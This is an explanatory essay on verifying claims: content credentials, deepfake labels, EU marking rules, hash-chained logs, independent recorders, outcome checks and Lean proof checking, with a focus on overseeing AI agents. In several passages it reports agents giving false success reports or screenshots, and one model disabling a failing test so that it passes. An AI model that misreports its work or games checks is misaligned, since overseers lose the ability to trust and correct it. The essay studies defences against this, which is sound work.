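The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group founded in 2021 whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It publishes a standard for recording provenance, which is verifiable information about where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. These records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

1. The camera records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as when and where it took the picture. An AI image generator would record that an AI system made the image.
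2. The camera computes a hash of the picture and includes it with the assertions. This binds them to the picture, because the hash won't match any other.
3. The camera signs the whole bundle with its private key. The signer is therefore normally a device or program, not the photographer.
4. The camera stores the signed bundle inside the image file.
5. A viewer opens the file in a program that supports the standard. The program recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, it displays a badge or icon.

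If a newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed bundle that records the crop. If the program doesn't support the standard, the cropped picture no longer matches its hash. A supporting program can still sign the cropped version later, and under C2PA's rules the signer then implicitly vouches for the crop. The viewer then has to trust the last signer as well as the camera.

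A valid credential is good evidence that the protected parts of a file have not changed since signing, and that the signer held a key with a trusted certificate. It doesn't prove that a picture's caption is accurate. C2PA warns in its explainer that provenance alone can't establish whether content is true.

If the browser alone could use the signing key, a valid signature on a screenshot would let the shop manager rule out a payment page that the agent had drawn itself. But the signature would remain valid even if the bank later rejected the payment.

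### Missing, misused and revoked credentials

Credentials are easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that taking a screenshot of a picture, re-encoding it or uploading it to most platforms removes them. C2PA offers a partial remedy, an invisible watermark that helps software find a stored copy of the credential. But C2PA's security notes state that the standard does not protect against someone removing a credential completely.

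A missing credential is weak evidence of a fake. The first consumer camera to support the C2PA standard, a Leica, came out only in October 2023, so most genuine photographs presumably have no credential. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without one.

A valid credential can also be wrong about where a picture came from. In late August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a way around it within about a week. He copied a picture taken on a camera without the signing feature onto the Z6 III's memory card, then used the Z6 III's multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own.

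Horshack later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He didn't have to break the cryptography, because the camera signed whatever its software passed to it.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, which should have made programs reject the signatures. Golaszewski, an academic security researcher, tested whether they did, with Krawetz and other colleagues, in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). One checking program still reported a signature from a camera with a revoked certificate as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

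The same analysis found other weaknesses:

- An attacker can replace the signed file's timestamp without detection.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location outside the protected part of the file. The researchers changed the location, and a checking program displayed the false one without a warning.
- An image from an Arizona election office's trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. A failed check is therefore not proof of tampering.

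Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses. That seems right for anyone who would treat a badge as proof. But most of these faults can be fixed, and C2PA and Google have already adopted some of the team's suggestions. A credential that passes careful checking still makes forgery harder.

No such repair exists when a forger displays an AI-generated picture on a sharp screen and photographs it with a camera that has not been tampered with. Every assertion in the credential would be true, because that camera did take that photograph at that time. The signature would also be valid, although a camera that also measured depth might reveal the flat screen.

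### How people interpret labels

Even a perfect credential helps only if people understand it. heise online's *Photo news* compares C2PA's certificates with the browser padlock, which many people ignored and others mistook for a sign that a site was honest. People may misread credentials in the same way. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), programs display credentials inconsistently, and researchers still need to study how people respond when only some of the content they see has them.

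Researchers know more about simple labels such as "AI-generated". In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images, as intended. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones.

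The participants seem to have judged the claim by the label, although the label described only the picture. A newspaper can illustrate a true story about a flood with an AI-generated image, and someone lying about a flood can use a real photograph of an older one.

Pennycook and colleagues had found a similar side effect in 2020, which they called the implied truth effect. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people became more inclined to believe headlines without warnings. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* quotes them as saying that a missing warning could mean either that nobody has checked the headline or that someone has verified it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

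When a platform labels AI-generated pictures, it is reasonable to trust the unlabelled ones somewhat more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and the platform labels 150 of those. Of the 850 unlabelled pictures, 50 are then AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated falls from 20% to about 6%. It would be a mistake to conclude that an unlabelled picture's caption is also much more likely to be true.

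Labels have less effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. This is not necessarily a failure, since a good argument doesn't become worse because a machine wrote it, whereas a video of a confession is evidence only if the person really confessed.

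### Deepfakes that people know are fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people ignore a video confession after learning that it is fake. In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read that this video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

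Participants then rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

| Warning before the video | Deepfake confession | Real confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, so the deepfake raised belief in the official's guilt by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, more than a third as much. Across the experiments, most participants relied on the deepfake despite the specific warning, including people who said they believed it was fake.

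The general warning also lowered belief in the real confession by about 0.7 points, although it gave viewers no reason to doubt that video in particular. A guilty official could exploit this kind of doubt to dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

The experiment may overstate how much people rely on known fakes. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that, because the official was fictional, some participants may have taken the video as the story's account of what he had done. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each. The results still suggest that an overseer who sees a convincing screenshot and then learns that it is unreliable may not fully discount it.

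### The European Union's marking rules

The EU has nonetheless required marks and labels by law since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the rules, which place different duties on the companies that provide AI systems and on the organisations and professionals that use them.

Providers must put a mark that software can detect on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) noted that day that the grace period had ended.

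Professional users must visibly label deepfakes no later than the first time someone sees or hears them, and an invisible mark isn't enough. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. People who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

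Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. One part covers marking by providers and the other covers labelling by users, with an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

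These rules will probably do little for people who oversee AI agents. The marking duty doesn't cover source code or messages that pass only between machines. Where it does apply, the mark shows that an AI system produced something. The shop manager already knows that an AI wrote the agent's report, and the mark doesn't show whether the refund went through.

Article 12 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that this duty will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about what an agent did.

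### A chain of hashes

A log grows all day, so signing it once at the end would leave earlier entries unprotected for hours. A hash chain protects each entry as the software writes it, by including the previous hash in the next calculation:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the newest entry, and h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the entry before it.

For example, a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund in pounds, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 1, so a first refund of £30 gives 31 × 1 + 30 = 61. In the right half of the table, someone has changed the second refund from £45 to £450.

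| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund in altered log | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30 | 61 | £30 | 61 |
| 2 | £45 | 93 | £450 | 13 |
| 3 | £20 | 90 | £20 | 35 |

The change affects the hash of every later entry, including the third, whose refund is still £20. If someone alters only the amount, the old hash of 93 stays beside it, and a program that recalculates the hash will get 13. With this toy function, it is easy to find another refund that gives 93, such as £142. Real hash functions are designed to make finding such a match practically impossible.

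But someone who can rewrite the whole log can replace 93 with 13 and 90 with 35, and the altered log will pass every internal check. The manager can detect this change, or a change to any other entry, only with a copy of the original last hash, 90, kept where the person or agent who rewrote the log couldn't reach it.

Several 2026 proposals apply protected logs to AI agents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain that records each decision to allow or refuse an agent's tool call. Operators can copy its latest hash to outside storage that doesn't permit changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain for this purpose, so that outsiders don't have to trust the company that runs the log. An auditor, a customer or a public timestamping service could hold the hash just as well, provided they wouldn't help hide a change.

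A chain with an outside copy of the hash could have exposed any changes that OpenAI's agents made to finished transcript entries in 2026, but not entries that were false when the software first wrote them.

### A recorder the agent can't reach

A hash chain can show that a record was changed after it was written, but not that it was false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this limit by having a scaffold write false records. The scaffold is the software that connects an agent to its tools, and it usually keeps the record too. It left the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain that the scaffold computed over its own record passed the check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the scaffold wrote them.

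Records can also be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for programming, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved no record of either the reply or the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the records of those runs still looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

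The researchers therefore added a second recorder outside the scaffold's control. It logged all traffic between the scaffold and the model, along with the programs the scaffold ran and the files it changed. Software then compared the two records to find events missing from the scaffold's record and entries that appeared only there, which were probably fabricated.

The table compares this method with AI models and people reading the scaffold's records without the outside log. The researchers had altered some of the records in one place.

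| Who or what checked the record | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside log | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed the comparison rules beforehand, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. Gemini flagged more altered records than any other reader did, but it was only about twice as likely to flag an altered record as an unaltered one.

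The second recorder also has limits. In one experiment, a scaffold changed a failing test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the log of traffic between them contained the same false result. Only the record of the programs that had run revealed the change. A company that controls the outside log could also rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers compared 708 logged model calls with copies held by the model's provider, and all matched. But no task ran for more than seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on agents that work for days.

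Zhao makes the same point about missing entries with an invented example. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log contains three emails with attachments, and all its signatures and hashes are valid. The firm's mail server, which other staff run, shows that the agent's account sent four such emails. The signatures protect the three entries but can't reveal that a fourth is missing. Zhao proves that no sound check can confirm such a claim if the agent could have broken the rule without changing any independent record.

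But a single clear violation can disprove the claim. In another part of the example, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions recorded no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy. Even a properly recorded approval would not show that the person understood what they were approving.

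### Signed receipts and sealed tests

Signatures can also help check an agent's report against its actions. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs a receipt for every call, recording the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, and the number of results. If the agent reports finding five orders and the receipt records three, a program can detect the mismatch. If the agent reports a call that has no receipt, that is evidence that it invented the call. But a receipt is only as accurate as the tool's response. The software would have signed a valid receipt for the false success message that experimenters sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro during its product return.

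A related proposal concerns AI companies' test results. A customer who reads that a model passed a safety test can't easily tell whether the company tested the same model it sells. It could help to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor where even the computer's owner can't read or alter the work in progress.

In a procedure called remote attestation, the processor can sign a report containing a hash of the program it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the report also includes a fresh number chosen by the person requesting it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests this way and publishing the signed results in a public registry. Outsiders could then confirm which model each test was run on, even if the company kept the model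 secret and the tester kept the questions secret.

They would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer and judge whether the test was any good. When o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of fixing the bug, the tests did pass. If that run had taken place inside a trusted execution environment, the processor would have signed the passing result.

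## Checking the claim by another route, 1979 to 2026

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to lower the reactor's pressure, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, but a light in the control room suggested the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

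The light had been installed because a relief valve had stuck open at the plant a year earlier. It looked the same whether or not the valve responded to the signal, so it was not evidence that the valve had closed. The President's Commission found that both the light and poor training added to the operators' confusion.

Other instruments responded to the escaping water itself. BTW Media lists a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, a sump that was filling up, rising radiation and falling coolant pressure. But no display combined these readings to show clearly that the valve was open. The leak lasted about two hours and 22 minutes before operators closed a second valve further down the pipe.

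AI agents' records also mix commands with facts about the world. When the shop's agent asks the payment company for a £30 refund, its tool call is a command, and the reply "request accepted" shows that the company received it. Neither line in the log shows that the customer has the money. A signature on the log would prove only that nobody had altered those lines.

### A second channel that belonged to the fraudsters

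A second channel is another way to learn about the same fact, one that the party making the claim doesn't control. The most successful participant in the 2006 phishing experiment used one by typing each company's address into a new window instead of following a link.

The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in January 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong relied on a second channel that the fraudsters also controlled. The employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) says the employee first suspected phishing, but dropped those doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues but were all deepfakes. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to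 the South China Morning Post.

The same people had sent the message and set up the video call, so the call was not an independent check. The extra faces in the meeting added no evidence either, because one party had produced them all. Moving from a message to a video call still felt like checking, and before deepfakes it would have been a fairly good check.

The fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with Arup's headquarters, Dezeen reports. By the time the police heard about it on 29 January, all 15 transfers had gone through, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). A call to headquarters before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

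### Calling back

The FBI counted losses from AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 Internet Crime Report, released in April 2026. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost to all the crimes in the report (SecureWorld, *FBI*, 2026). The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

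SecureWorld calls the AI figure a floor, which is plausible because victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI. The category also includes fake social media profiles and identity documents, so the figure doesn't show how much people lost to faked voices and video.

In December 2024, the FBI advised people who receive a suspicious call to hang up, look up the organisation's number and call it. It also suggested that families agree on a secret word. Calling back works if the number didn't come from the fraudster, because someone who controls an incoming call doesn't control who answers at the real organisation. A secret word works because recordings of someone's voice, however good, don't contain it, until a fraudster learns the word, for example by reading the family's messages.

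There is little evidence of how often people follow such rules or how much money the rules save. The FBI's figures record losses, so they leave out anyone who called back and lost nothing. The Arup case shows that contacting headquarters can expose a fraud, but also that a fraudster can discourage employees from doing so by presenting the transaction as secret. In the 2007 experiment with bank customers, a short excuse on the page led most people to ignore a rule their bank had repeatedly given them.

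A company would therefore do better to build the rule into its payment system. The system could block payments to a new account until a second employee had called a number already on file. A fraudster would then have to deceive two people through different channels, and the first employee could not skip the check under pressure.

### Asking the database

People who oversee AI agents can often check outcomes directly, by looking at what an agent's claim describes instead of at a record of it. For example, a manager can query the payment database if an agent says it issued a refund, or open the files if it says it updated 15 of them. Advani's customer-service study used this kind of outcome check to find agents that had claimed success after failing.

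For software, the equivalent is to rerun the tests on a clean machine. The reviewer puts the submitted code on a computer with none of the agent's other files or settings, then runs a copy of the tests that the agent could not edit. This catches code that passed only because the agent weakened a test or left a file on its own machine, but it misses defects the tests don't cover.

In the shop example, when 60% of failures come with a success screenshot, a manager who sees one can be 86.7% sure that the task succeeded. Suppose that a program the agent can't influence then queries the database, and that the query shows success for 98% of successful tasks and 2% of failed ones. Among the tasks with success screenshots, it would show success for about 768 of the 784 that succeeded but only two or three of the 120 that failed.

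| What the manager learns after seeing the screenshot | Likelihood ratio | Belief in success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | – | 86.7% |
| Independent query shows success | 49 | 99.7% |
| Independent query shows no success | 0.02 | 11.8% |
| Agent says that its own query showed success | 1.03 | 87.1% |

The last row assumes that the agent would report a successful query in 98% of successes and in 95% of the failures where it had already supplied a misleading screenshot. At those rates, the manager gains almost nothing by asking the agent for more evidence. The numbers are invented, but an agent that misreports a result in one form may well misreport it in another.

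The independent query makes the screenshot nearly redundant. On its own, it would raise the manager's belief from the original 80% to 99.5%.

These figures also hold only if the query and the screenshot go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the customer's bank rejects the refund after the payment company has marked it as paid, the company's web page and database may both show "Refunded", because both use the same entry. The manager would then need a later record from the bank. Without it, the query may show only that the company ordered the refund, just as the light at Three Mile Island showed only that a command had been sent.

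### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at one line per second would take more than two years of full-time work.

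Within a day, people who knew Lean well had accepted the claim. The presentation can't have convinced them. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) called the announcement unconventional and read it as "a paean to Claude".

The important part was the kernel, a relatively small program at the centre of Lean that accepts a proof only if each step follows from Lean's rules. Its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how well they explained it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four for Alpöge's proof.

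1. **Is the statement right?** The Riemann hypothesis was already written out in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
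4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The final checks used an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted instructions for repeating the checks, with hashes so that others could confirm they had the same files. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another just over three minutes on 64. Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and published the scripts (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That would have been a reason for doubt if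 no one else had checked, but anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks without Claude Code.

On the same day, another proposed proof appeared with a different kind of support. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months, and that he had "great faith in Brian's judgement". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to help find problems in the draft, according to the Taiwanese news report *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026). The chapter meant to reach the conclusion was still a placeholder.

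Persiflage thought Vakil, the society's president, was wrong to implicitly endorse the draft, but Vakil had asked people to check it quickly and later declined to vouch for it. An expert's opinion is still useful evidence, but nobody else can repeat Conrad's months of reading.

### What a passing check leaves open

A checker can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves what people think it does. Buzzard gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The attempt covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

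A proof can also be valid but prove less than the headline claim. In October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical papers, many with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did.

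The code also doesn't show that a written proof published with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the argument in its accompanying text. This doesn't invalidate the formal proof, but anyone who wants to rely on the text has to check that too.

A picture of a passing check is even weaker evidence. The security firm Trail of Bits published a screenshot in which Lean displayed blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a margin. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that the proof exploited a bug in how Lean cut up pieces of text. Lean really did display the check marks, so even an unaltered screenshot could have misled someone who didn't rerun the proof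 with other checkers.

This is why Buzzard refused to vouch for Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of the same theorem until he had seen it compile. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

### When two checkers make different mistakes

Using several checkers protects against a bug in one of them only if the others reject the same false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers generated by a simple rule. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker.

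In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, traced this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and that part happened to contain something the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, also had the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within about an hour of receiving the report, and nanoda's developers had fixed their checker a week earlier.

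Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof system, took the episode as a reason to doubt the whole approach. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had passed. De Moura partly answers this by reporting that an OpenAI system built to find security flaws discovered several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody seems to have used those mistakes in a published proof, so Paulson may still be right about real cases, but a second checker that would have blocked several possible false proofs is clearly worth running.

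Lean's developers have since tried to make it less likely that the checkers share the same flaws. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker formally proven to accept only consistent mathematics. The software that turns con-leche into a working program could still introduce a bug, so the developers made a second version in another programming language, Rust. The two languages' tools are unlikely to have the same bug.

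The checks are still not fully independent. Claude helped produce the Riemann proof and also wrote one of its checkers, con-leche, under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. This would be troubling if con-leche were the only checker, but nanoda, which a person wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

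### Costs, quality and harm done first

Some outcome checks take far more computing resources than others. A database query takes almost none, while checking the Riemann proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions. De Moura warns that the current way of running outside checkers won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

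Checking only a sample takes less work but, as with transcripts, easily misses rare errors. If an agent has summarised 100 contracts and got five wrong, a person would have to reread 45 of the contracts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Overseers cannot check some work just by looking up a record. A database can show that a refund arrived, but not that a planning brief is wise or that a security audit found every flaw. An overseer can check parts of such work, for instance by confirming that the agent opened each file or by planting a few known defects to see whether it reports them, but judging the rest requires someone who understands the subject. Even the Riemann proof has this problem, because the checkers established that it is correct without explaining why. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen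 statements that it did not prove.

A check can also come too late. Arup's employee discovered the fraud only after the money had gone, and an agent that emails a customer's records to the wrong address can't take them back. Overseers can do some checks before the irreversible step, such as confirming the recipient and amount of a payment. But they can confirm that a refund has arrived only after sending it, so for actions like these they have to limit how much an agent can do before the first result comes back.
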